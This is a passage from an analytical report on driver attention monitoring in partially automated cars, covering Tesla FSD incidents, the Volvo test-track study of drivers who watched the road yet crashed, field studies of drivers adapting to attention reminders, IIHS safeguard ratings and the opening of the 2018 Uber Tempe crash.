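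### Forty-three videos of apparently sleeping drivers

In 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois cited the videos in a letter to the US transportation secretary on 9 September. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from his office, lists his questions, which include whether NHTSA has tested the monitoring with the camera obstructed and what findings would make it a safety defect. He asked for an answer by 30 September, but it is unclear whether he received one.

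If even one of these drivers was really asleep under camera monitoring, the system can fail to keep a driver awake. But a clip usually leaves out important details. Carscoops describes a clip of a woman nodding off in a Model X on a highway, but it was unclear whether the car was running FSD or Autopilot. A short clip might also end before the car gives a warning, and an older one might show a car that was checking only steering-wheel torque.

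The videos can't show how common sleeping is without data on the total hours people drove with the system on and the chance that someone films a sleeping driver, posts the video and NBC finds it. The 17 videos from 2026 would represent 1,700 episodes if that chance were 1 in 100, or 1.7 million if it were 1 in 100,000. The count of 17 in part of one year, against 26 in all earlier years, also doesn't establish that the problem is growing, because more people may be using FSD or filming those who do.

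The selection could also exaggerate the system's failures, since people are unlikely to post a video of a driver who looked away for four seconds, got a warning and looked back. Tesla is in the best position to supply a denominator, for example by publishing the number of attention warnings and strikeouts per million miles, if its cars report them. Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA what Tesla had told the agency about how often drivers disengage.

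His office also cites NBC's report that some drivers said they had evaded the camera by wearing sunglasses or blocking its view. According to Tesla's manual, monitoring stays active when the driver wears sunglasses, and both accounts could be true. If the monitor then relies only on head tracking, it could miss a driver who dozes with their head up.

He also objects to what the car does after it detects a problem. WIRED reported that a 2025 update displayed the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". The message encourages a drowsy driver to switch on a system that needs an alert supervisor, just when the car has detected signs that the driver isn't alert. Such a driver may well still be safer with FSD steering than without it for the few minutes it takes to find somewhere to stop.

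Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also sent a mixed message about supervision. Lambert (2026), in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*, reported that in September 2026 Musk amplified a video of a 98-year-old who admitted that he doesn't watch the road while using FSD. The video gives owners a different idea of the driver's job than the manual does.

### Katy, June 2026

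On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through an intersection in Katy, Texas, where drivers had to turn right, and crashed into a house. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The crash killed a 76-year-old woman inside the house.

Reports differ on which system the driver was using. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* names Autopilot. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The best evidence is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), which identifies the system as FSD (Supervised). It also reports that, according to data recovered from the car, the driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100 percent.

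FSD was both engaged and overridden, which is consistent with Tesla's manuals. They describe pressing the accelerator as a way to make the car go faster while FSD is on, and don't list it among the ways to cancel FSD, which include braking and taking over the steering. The preliminary report doesn't establish whether FSD was still steering at the end.

The pedal reading is very good evidence against FSD having chosen that speed. *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, had said the same within days, adding that the car reached 73 mph and that the pedal stayed down even after the crash. Covering Katy writes that the NTSB's findings "independently corroborate" Tesla's account. The agency is independent, but both accounts rely on data from the same car, so they would share any error in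 its pedal sensor, though there is no particular reason to suspect one. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that in December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition about sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas, having found no evidence that the alleged electronics flaw caused the incidents it reviewed.

The pedal reading is much weaker evidence about the driver's state. A driver could produce a reading of 100 percent by trying to go faster, by mistaking the accelerator for the brake, or by losing consciousness with a foot on the pedal. A monitoring system that counted any driver input as engagement would have rated this driver as highly engaged as he drove into a house. Images from the cabin camera might show whether his eyes were open, but the preliminary report doesn't mention any.

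The NTSB is still determining the probable cause, although The Next Web's summary states that the agency found the driver, not FSD, to be the cause. NHTSA is conducting its own investigation. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's broader defence is that FSD prevents far more crashes than it causes. Musk and other executives have said it is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* summarises a Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla counted only crashes with airbag deployments for its own cars but all crashes for other cars. The investigation also found that Tesla compared its cars with an average US vehicle that is much older and lacks newer safety features.

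The first problem could account for most of the claimed advantage. NHTSA found that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as average would therefore seem safer by a factor of

1 / 0.18 ≈ 5.6

if it counted only its airbag crashes. Correcting a tenfold advantage for this leaves

10 × 0.18 = 1.8

This estimate is rough. Tesla's published Autopilot figures also count crashes that set off only a seat-belt tensioner or the device that lifts the hood to protect pedestrians. If its FSD figures do too, the correction should be smaller. But NHTSA found that Tesla doesn't learn of every severe crash, because a car may have no mobile signal or may lose its antenna in the impact. Counting the missing crashes would reduce Tesla's apparent advantage, as would adjusting for the age of the other cars.

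Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 to ask whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data. A Tesla manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, a figure that assumed every vehicle in the United States was replaced by a Tesla using FSD. The regulators said they would "look behind headline figures".

None of this shows that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. It may well be safer, since software doesn't get tired and a human can catch some of its mistakes. NHTSA's count of Autopilot crashes can't refute that claim, because it doesn't include mileage. NHTSA said its finding of a defect did not rest on a simple comparison of crash rates. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) examines Musk's argument that FSD "enables safer mobility" for older people. That argument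 is also plausible for a driver with slow reactions, though slow reactions make supervising harder too.

As with Autopilot, even a fair crash rate would measure the software and the driver together. Suppose that a crash happens whenever the software makes a dangerous error and the driver fails to correct it:

crashes = dangerous errors × share that the driver fails to correct

If Tesla's software improves while its drivers pay less attention, the crash rate could stay the same or fall, but the drivers would be less prepared for the errors that remain. In a hypothetical example, software that makes 10 dangerous errors per million miles, with drivers who miss 10 percent of them, results in one crash per million miles. The crash rate is the same if the software makes 2 errors and drivers miss half of them.

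## A test-track experiment on drivers who watched the road and still crashed

A driver can watch the road and still fail to correct the automation. The best evidence comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a Volvo Cars study that put drivers in a highly reliable automated car on a test track and then let the car drive toward an obstacle. Of the 76 drivers who had to avoid the obstacle themselves, 21 (28 percent) hit it, most of them while watching the road.

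### Half an hour of flawless driving

The study had 106 participants, all Volvo employees who did not develop driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of an XC90 that steered itself and kept a constant distance behind a second, robot-controlled XC90, usually at 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object, either a filled garbage bag or a balloon replica of a stationary car. The participant then had about 3 seconds before reaching it. The object had also been visible from a bend 14 seconds away, until the lead car hid it again.

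In the first of three experiments, 30 people got brief instructions to supervise, were told to keep their hands off the wheel and received no reminders. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked for the object by itself, and only one driver steered before it did.

The other 76 drivers had more help, but the car did not brake for them. Sixteen read a two-page manual about the system's limits and their responsibility for safety. Sixty took a 30-minute class, usually days earlier, where they learned that the system did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer themselves. All 76 got a reminder if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, or for much of a longer period. A researcher in the back seat triggered these reminders while watching video of the driver's face, so they didn't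 depend on gaze-tracking software. Half of the drivers who took the class also got a reminder whenever their hands had been off the wheel for 5 seconds.

| Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Object | Hit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 |
| 15 | Class | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 |
| 15 | Class | Eyes | Balloon car | 3 |
| 15 | Class | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 |
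| 15 | Class | Eyes and hands | Balloon car | 5 |

The groups differ by only one or two crashes, which could easily be chance. Nine of the 30 drivers with hands-on reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who took the same class without them. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from holding the wheel, but it clearly did not stop drivers from crashing.

### What a perfect gaze log would have recorded

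The reminders got people to watch the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, drivers with reminders looked ahead 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment.

The researchers coded every glance by hand from video. All five drivers who crashed after reading the manual watched the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. Ten of the 16 who crashed after taking the class did the same, while the other six looked away at some point. So 15 of the 21 drivers who crashed had been watching the road without a break for at least five seconds. According to the study's abstract, all 21 crashed "with their eyes on the conflict object", which omits that six of them had just looked away.

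Gaze still carried some information. Among the 60 drivers who took the class, the share who crashed was

looked away in the last five seconds: 6 / 9 ≈ 67%

watched the road throughout: 10 / 51 ≈ 20%

Looking away was associated with crashing, although nine drivers are too few to show how strongly. One in five of the drivers with no recorded lapses in attention also crashed. In the San Antonio crash, the detailed gaze trace showed a problem that the stored label had hidden. But for 15 of the Volvo drivers who crashed, even a perfectly accurate trace would have shown full attention. Adding an accurate record of their hands would not have reliably revealed a problem either, since seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on groups were holding the wheel.

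### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. After the drive, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Those who crashed averaged 6.2, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. Eleven of the 16 who crashed after taking the class said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer, but thought the car would. Others pointed out that the car had made no mistakes up to then. They had heard about a limitation in the class, but half an hour of smooth driving had apparently influenced them more.

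Drivers had little time to hesitate. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 58 metres in 3 seconds and needs about 19 metres to brake to a stop at 1 g. That leaves about 39 metres, or 2 seconds, for the driver to decide and get a foot on the brake. A driver who spent those 2 seconds waiting to see what the car would do could no longer stop in time, but might still have steered around the object.

But lack of time can't fully explain why drivers failed to intervene. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane with each of the 16 drivers who had read the manual. Six of them didn't intervene, and the car took 8 to 18 seconds to steer itself back.

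A rival explanation is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes Neisser's demonstration, in which most people counting passes between basketball players failed to see a woman with an umbrella walk across the court. Something similar may have happened on the bend. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object before the lead car swerved, although their eyes had been on the path towards it while it was visible. Victor and colleagues think wrong predictions fit the evidence better. Both explanations could be right, since inattentional blindness could explain why drivers missed the object early on, and misplaced trust could explain why they did not act once it was in the open.

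The interviews can't separate the two very well, because people don't always know what they did, let alone why. Two of the six drivers who steered in the first experiment didn't know they had.

Automated steering may also weaken the link between what drivers see and how they steer. In manual driving, people continuously use what they see to guide their steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead more often than manual drivers did, but drove less stably once they took over to avoid an obstacle. A camera system that scored drivers on looking ahead would have given higher scores to the drivers who then performed worse.

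### What the track leaves out

The 28 percent figure should not be applied to public roads. The participants knew they were in a study, two researchers rode with them, and the balloon car did not look real. Some said hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene. They might well have behaved differently if the obstacle had been a person. None of the groups drove manually, so it is also unclear how many people driving without automation would have hit an object revealed 3 seconds ahead.

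The car's reliability also matters, because a system that makes regular mistakes gives drivers practice in correcting it, and this one made almost none before the obstacle. Most participants also faced only one surprise. Of the 16 who faced two, five still crashed a quarter of an hour after seeing the car drift out of its lane. Drivers who own such a car for months could become warier than these participants if it often makes mistakes, or more trusting if it rarely does.

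These limits affect estimates of how often watchful drivers fail to act. But even a few drivers who crash while watching the road and holding the wheel show that a record of eyes and hands doesn't establish that a driver understood the need to act.

### Measuring a mind that is elsewhere

Most recent research on detecting what gaze direction misses looks for cognitive distraction, which means thinking about something other than driving. Many of the drivers on the Volvo track were probably thinking about the road but wrong about what the car would do, so even a perfect detector of cognitive distraction could have missed them.

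An alarm for mind-wandering would also go off often. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving* reports mind-wandering rates of 49 percent among risky drivers and 36 percent among safe ones during a one-hour simulated drive. If minds wander that much on ordinary trips, finding that a driver's mind was wandering before a crash would be weak evidence of what caused it.

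One candidate measure is how widely a driver's gaze spreads. In the study by Halin and colleagues, drivers looked around less while doing sums, but cruise control narrowed their horizontal gaze by about as much, so a narrow gaze could be a sign of either. More automation may have the opposite effect, since *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that gaze spreads more widely during hands-off Level 2 driving. A threshold chosen for one system could therefore easily be wrong for another.

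*Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation* (Bakhchina, Arutyunova and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger simulator study, in which 685 people did a memory task while driving. A workload questionnaire distinguished driving with the task from driving without it with up to 81 percent accuracy, but a car can't give its driver a questionnaire every few minutes. Gaze measures were best at distinguishing stages of the highway and urban drives, so they seem to have responded more to the road than to the extra mental load.

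Pupils look more promising because they widen with mental effort. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, measured the pupils of 38 drivers in a simulator, using an infrared camera from Seeing Machines, which employs two of the researchers. On one drive, people supervised the automation while listening to digits and repeating the one from two steps earlier. Their pupils averaged 4.12 millimetres, compared with 3.83 without the task, and three people's pupils shrank. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of drivers would show the increase.

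The pupil measures hardly predicted how quickly drivers took over, though, and an earlier analysis of the same data had found that the memory task did not slow them down. A pupil record could therefore reflect a driver's mental load accurately but be of little use for judging whether the driver could respond. The simulator also kept the lighting at a constant daytime level. On a real road, pupils react to tunnels, low sun and oncoming headlights, so the difference of 0.29 millimetres would be hard to detect without also measuring the light.

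Another approach compares the driver's gaze with what is happening on the road. Staring at a traffic light makes sense while waiting at it, but staring at a parked car while driving past may not. In *EyeCue*, Zhang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,662 clips that combine gaze data with video of the scene ahead. It correctly classified 74 percent of clips as attentive or distracted, and over 70 percent across different road types, weather and times of day, which is some evidence that the method works beyond a single setting. But the clips came from four existing datasets, and the researchers had to add the distraction labels to much of the material themselves. The accuracy figure measures agreement with those labels, which nobody can check against what the drivers were thinking.

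Results from real Level 2 driving are weaker. In *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues (2026) used a wristband to record pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement on public roads. Most of the data came from one driver, over 26 sessions. A model trained on that driver's own data sorted 60 percent of samples correctly into four classes, compared with 50 percent for a model trained on other people. Guessing would get 25 percent if the classes were equally common. The classes were parts of the test script, which included resting in a parked car, driving manually and reacting to a sudden noise. Telling these apart is much easier than telling an attentive supervisor from an inattentive one on the same stretch of motorway.

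### Predicting readiness to take over

Some researchers try to predict whether the driver could take over without estimating the driver's mental state. For *Driver-Net*, Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) filmed 30 people with three cameras in a simulator of a Level 3 car. Their neural network classifies the driver as "ready" or "not ready" based on head angle, posture and hand positions over 1.6 seconds.

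Rezaei and Azarmi report an accuracy of up to 95.8 percent, but in their detailed results that figure is precision, a different measure. Accuracy was 95.1 percent on the test videos and 95.4 percent when they repeated the training on different parts of the data. The split between training and test videos is a bigger concern. The dataset had 540 clips, each filmed from three angles, and they used 1,222 videos for training and 398 for testing. Neither number is divisible by three, so at least one clip must have had views in both sets. If many did, the network was partly tested on moments that were also in its training data.

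The network was trained on the judgments of two expert reviewers, who watched the recordings and decided whether each driver was ready at the end of the clip. It therefore predicts the reviewers' opinion, and even a flawless score would not mean that it could predict takeovers. A driver sitting upright, facing ahead and holding the wheel would probably look ready to the reviewers, so the network would probably classify the driver as ready too, whether or not the driver knew when to act.

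Predicting actual outcomes seems to be harder. *Highly automated driving* modelled whether drivers in a simulator succeeded in taking over, based on their visual attention and executive abilities. The model was correct 70.8 percent of the time and identified 60.4 percent of the failures. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, used pupil size and eye movements from the last five seconds to predict how fast drivers would respond. They could use only 108 of their 168 trials, from 27 of 42 participants, and data loss would probably be greater in a car on the road than in a laboratory.

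Such a model needs information about the hazard as well as the driver's state. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator take over for either a pedestrian or a crash scene while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the task did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres. The same driver in the same state may be ready for one hazard and not for another, so a single readiness score stored before a crash would be hard to interpret without a record of what was on the road.

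According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, physical readiness and visual attention are the most consistently validated predictors of takeover time. These predictors are useful when a car issues a takeover request, because the driver has been alerted to act and the main uncertainty is how long that will take. On the Volvo track there was no request, so the drivers had to work out for themselves that the car would not respond. A Level 2 car on the road need not issue a request either.

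At least one patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (European Patent Office, 2020), filed in 2018, describes a way to estimate that missing quantity by evaluating the current risk that a driver expects the automation to do more or less than it can. A patent application doesn't have to show that the method works on real drivers.

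## How drivers adapt to attention reminders in field studies

The drivers on Volvo's test track used the automation for half an hour, but owners use it for months and get used to its reminders as well as its driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that researches and rates car safety, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study how drivers adapt, lending people cars for a month and filming them. Tesla drivers learned to stop reminders before they escalated, but they also took their hands off the wheel more and spent more time on other activities.

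### A month with Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had about 90 minutes of training and then used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car. At the time, Autopilot in these cars monitored the driver only by steering torque. Reminders began with a silent message on the central screen, which the driver could clear by turning the steering wheel slightly or moving a scroll wheel on it. If the driver did neither, usually for about 15 seconds, the reminder escalated to chimes and finally to a slowdown and a lockout for the rest of the trip.

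The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 reminders, or one every 3.2 miles. The NTSB cites the same figure from a 2025 study, which is probably the published version of this one and not separate evidence. All but 72 reminders ended at the silent first stage. Sixteen escalated to a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of those.

| Estimate | Week 1 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
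| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Over the whole month, about half of the first-stage reminders began when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Eight of the nine lockout sequences in which the researchers could see the driver's hands also began this way. Even a lockout, the system's most serious event, is therefore poor evidence that the driver had let go of the wheel beforehand.

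Combining the first and last rows of the table gives a rough count of how many reminders per 1,000 miles went to drivers who really had let go:

hands off: 262 × 0.20 ≈ 52 in week 1, 331 × 0.57 ≈ 189 in week 4

hand on: 262 × 0.80 ≈ 210 in week 1, 331 × 0.43 ≈ 142 in week 4

Reminders increased by 26 percent overall. Those to drivers with their hands off the wheel more than tripled, while those to drivers who were touching it fell by about a third. The breakdown is approximate because hand data were missing for almost a fifth of the first-stage reminders.

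### Better supervision or the least that works

The drop in escalated reminders could mean that drivers learned to supervise better, or that they learned the minimum action that the monitor registers as attention. Escalations would fall in either case, so distinguishing the two explanations requires other measures.

| Measure | If drivers supervise better | If drivers do the minimum | Change from week 1 to week 4 |
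| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalated reminders per mile | Fall | Fall | Fell by 64% |
| First-stage reminders per mile | Fall | Rise or stay the same | Rose by 26% |
| Hands after a reminder | Stay on longer | Come off quickly | Came off 1.09 s sooner |
| Non-driving activities around reminders | Fall | Rise or stay the same | Rose by 9 percentage points |
| Response to a hazard without a reminder | Improves | Doesn't improve | Not measured |

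Most of this evidence favours the second explanation. The reminders became shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put a hand back on it. Drivers may have become quicker at giving the car an input it accepted, for example by turning the wheel firmly enough the first time. Reminders also became more frequent, so the total time they were showing rose slightly, from about 970 to 1,040 seconds per 1,000 miles.

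The reminders also changed what drivers did with their hands more than where they looked. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 48 percent of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and 35 percent in the ten seconds after it. They looked at the road and mirrors 77 percent of the time before the reminder, 56 percent while it was showing, and 74 percent after. The drop during the reminder was mostly because drivers looked at the screen where the message was.

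Around first-stage reminders, glances to places such as the driver's lap rose by 9 percentage points over the month, but glances at the central screen fell by 8, so drivers looked at the road almost as much as before. The change was probably still for the worse, because the screen shows the car's speed and whether Autopilot is on.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers found "windows of opportunity" for other activities and learned to keep the reminders from escalating. IIHS president David Harkey attributed this to what drivers learned from the system. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), he said that if people learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

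The study can't show whether drivers supervised better or only did the minimum, because the researchers examined only the moments around reminders and could not code glances for about a third of them, often due to darkness or sunglasses. Whole-trip video would show whether drivers supervised better between reminders. An unannounced hazard, like the one on the Volvo track, would be a more direct test. Even if drivers did only the minimum, they may have become somewhat safer, since several short lapses could be less dangerous than one long one. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure.

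The rise in reminders, at least, is probably not limited to these 14 people. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) followed drivers for six to eight weeks and also found that warnings became more frequent with prolonged use.

### Multitasking with Volvo's Pilot Assist

A second study by IIHS and MIT measured distraction throughout highway trips. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each. Its Pilot Assist system also required hands on the wheel and used steering torque to detect them. The researchers analysed 8,619.5 miles of driving, most of it without automation, and coded how often drivers used a phone or the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or handled objects.

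Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, B between them and C after both. The table gives the share of time each group spent on these activities.

| Group | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
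| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

Groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and then multitasked over three times as much. But the increase is based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so the 24.7 percent of that time spent multitasking is about nine minutes. Nearly all of it went to things like eating and grooming, so a couple of long meals could account for it.

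When the percentages are weighted by hours driven, only group C was distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without automation over the whole month, at 32 percent of the time compared with 17 percent. Group A was distracted 11 percent of the time with Pilot Assist and 14 percent without automation, and group B 11 and 12 percent. IIHS says in its summary that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist, but this was true of all three only in the second half of the month.

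Most of the evidence comes from Group C, whose drivers multitasked heavily from the start. The researchers had recruited people for this group who did more highway driving, and had told them more about the system's benefits, so software was not the only difference between the groups. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have made drivers distracted sooner.

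These drivers also had the most insistent hands-on reminders, which Volvo had added in the second update. They had both hands off the wheel for no more than 2 percent of their time with Pilot Assist, about four seconds at a stretch. But they spent a third of their time with it doing something else, which a record of their hands would barely have shown.

An earlier paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), found that ten Volvo drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone as they used Pilot Assist. These drivers were group A, so the two papers are not independent evidence. When they used only adaptive cruise control and steered themselves, they were no more disengaged than in manual driving. Automated steering may therefore contribute more to disengagement than automated speed control.

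### Where drivers looked

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people commuting in a Tesla Model S for a week. The drivers spent 74 percent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 percent on the instrument panel, but their longest single glances and clusters of glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. Averages can hide a few very long looks away, which are the ones most likely to coincide with a hazard.

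Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in uneventful highway driving. Before the drivers switched it off, their most frequent and longest off-road glances were downwards or at the centre stack and were unrelated to driving. Of these glances, 22 percent exceeded the 2-second limit in the US guidelines. The drivers did not compensate for them by looking ahead for longer between glances.

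The same team's *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners, who changed their behaviour as soon as they switched Autopilot on. Glances down and at the centre stack rose above 18 percent, hands-free driving rose by 32 percent, and both stayed high until the drivers were about to switch Autopilot off. Mackworth's observers, by contrast, got worse gradually as they watched. The owners' behaviour looks more like a habit than fatigue, so rest breaks would probably not fix it.

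In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018) found no relation between whether Autopilot drivers had their eyes on the road and whether they had their hands on the wheel. Some drivers mostly held the wheel and others mostly didn't. If eyes and hands are unrelated in drivers generally, even a perfect hand sensor couldn't help determine whether a driver was watching the road.

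Some evidence suggests that drivers stay attentive. An earlier MIT study reported high "functional vigilance" among Autopilot users. The Drive objected in *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* that the short-term participants in MIT's research programme had passed background and driving-record checks and had more training than ordinary buyers. Mueller's drivers came from the same programme, so they might well have been more careful than ordinary new owners.

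### When drivers act to satisfy the measure

Torque that drivers apply to silence a reminder is weaker evidence of attention than torque from ordinary steering. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less informative when people try to satisfy it. Some drivers go further and deliberately defeat the sensors, and sellers have marketed devices meant to satisfy hands-on-wheel checks.

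Most drivers in the field studies needed no such device because they adjusted to the reminders, perhaps without noticing. In the Tesla study, MIT's video shows that hands-off driving and multitasking increased over the month, although an analyst with only a count of escalated reminders would conclude that supervision had improved greatly. The video remained useful partly because it didn't control anything in the car, so drivers couldn't avoid a reminder or a lockout by behaving well for the camera.

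As drivers adapt to reminders, a measure of attention remains more reliable if the action that satisfies it closely resembles supervision. A driver can nudge the wheel while reading a phone. Satisfying a camera-based monitor usually requires looking up, which at least gives the driver a chance to see a hazard, although the 0.2-second glance that reset Ford's timer is not much better than a nudge. Prompt responses to reminders may also become reflexive with experience, so they may be weaker evidence of attention after a year than in a driver's first week.

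### IIHS's safeguard ratings

In March 2024 IIHS began rating how well partial automation systems prevent misuse. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) requires a system rated good for driver monitoring to detect when the driver's eyes or head point down and when the driver's hands are off the wheel. To be rated good for attention reminders, the system must alert the driver in two ways, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds. (Euro NCAP expects a warning about a single long glance within 3 to 4 seconds.) By 20 seconds it must add a third kind of alert or start slowing the car. To be rated good for emergency procedures, it must start slowing the car within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation.

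IIHS also assesses lane changes, restarting after a stop, shared steering, and whether the system requires seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention. It sums the demerits across the seven categories. A total of up to 9 is rated good, up to 29 acceptable, up to 49 marginal, and anything higher poor. Poor driver monitoring adds 30 demerits, and a poor score for seat belts and the other safety features adds 50.

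IIHS rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The totals below follow from the category scores in IIHS's *partial automation safeguards*.

| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Safety features | Total demerits | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Good | 21 | Acceptable |
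| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Acceptable | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Acceptable | Good | 50 | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Poor | 73 | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | 125 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | 130 | Poor |

The overall IIHS rating is a bad guide to how well a car monitors attention. BlueCruise and Ford's other system had the best driver monitoring of the 14 systems tested, but BlueCruise got 50 of its 73 demerits for safety features. Super Cruise rated higher overall despite poor monitoring. Even Ford's systems failed to detect when the driver was holding a phone-sized foam block. IIHS tested Tesla software from before the December 2023 recall.

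The tests also can't measure adaptation, because a tester stages a lapse, records how the car responds, and usually resets the car before the next trial. BlueCruise earned a good score for its reminders, but those reminders did not stop the San Antonio driver from repeatedly glancing at the screen for a second or so.

The shared-steering category may do more to address adaptation, because it rewards cars that keep lane centring available while the driver steers. IIHS reports in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that drivers of such cars are more inclined to take an active role. They then have a reason to steer other than silencing a reminder.

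IIHS expected carmakers to improve quickly, but it does not appear to have rated any more systems. Its ratings page still listed only the original 14 in January 2026, and it announced no new safeguard ratings in its news from May to October of that year.

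## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the video that was not used for oversight

The MIT researchers watched video of drivers to learn how they adapt to partial automation. Uber also filmed the people who supervised its self-driving test cars, but its managers rarely watched the recordings. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone.

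### A paid supervisor in a test car

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The NTSB describes the system as intended for Level 4, while *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, calls the car Level 3. However, Vasquez's job was essentially that of a Level 2 driver. She had to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and step in without being asked.

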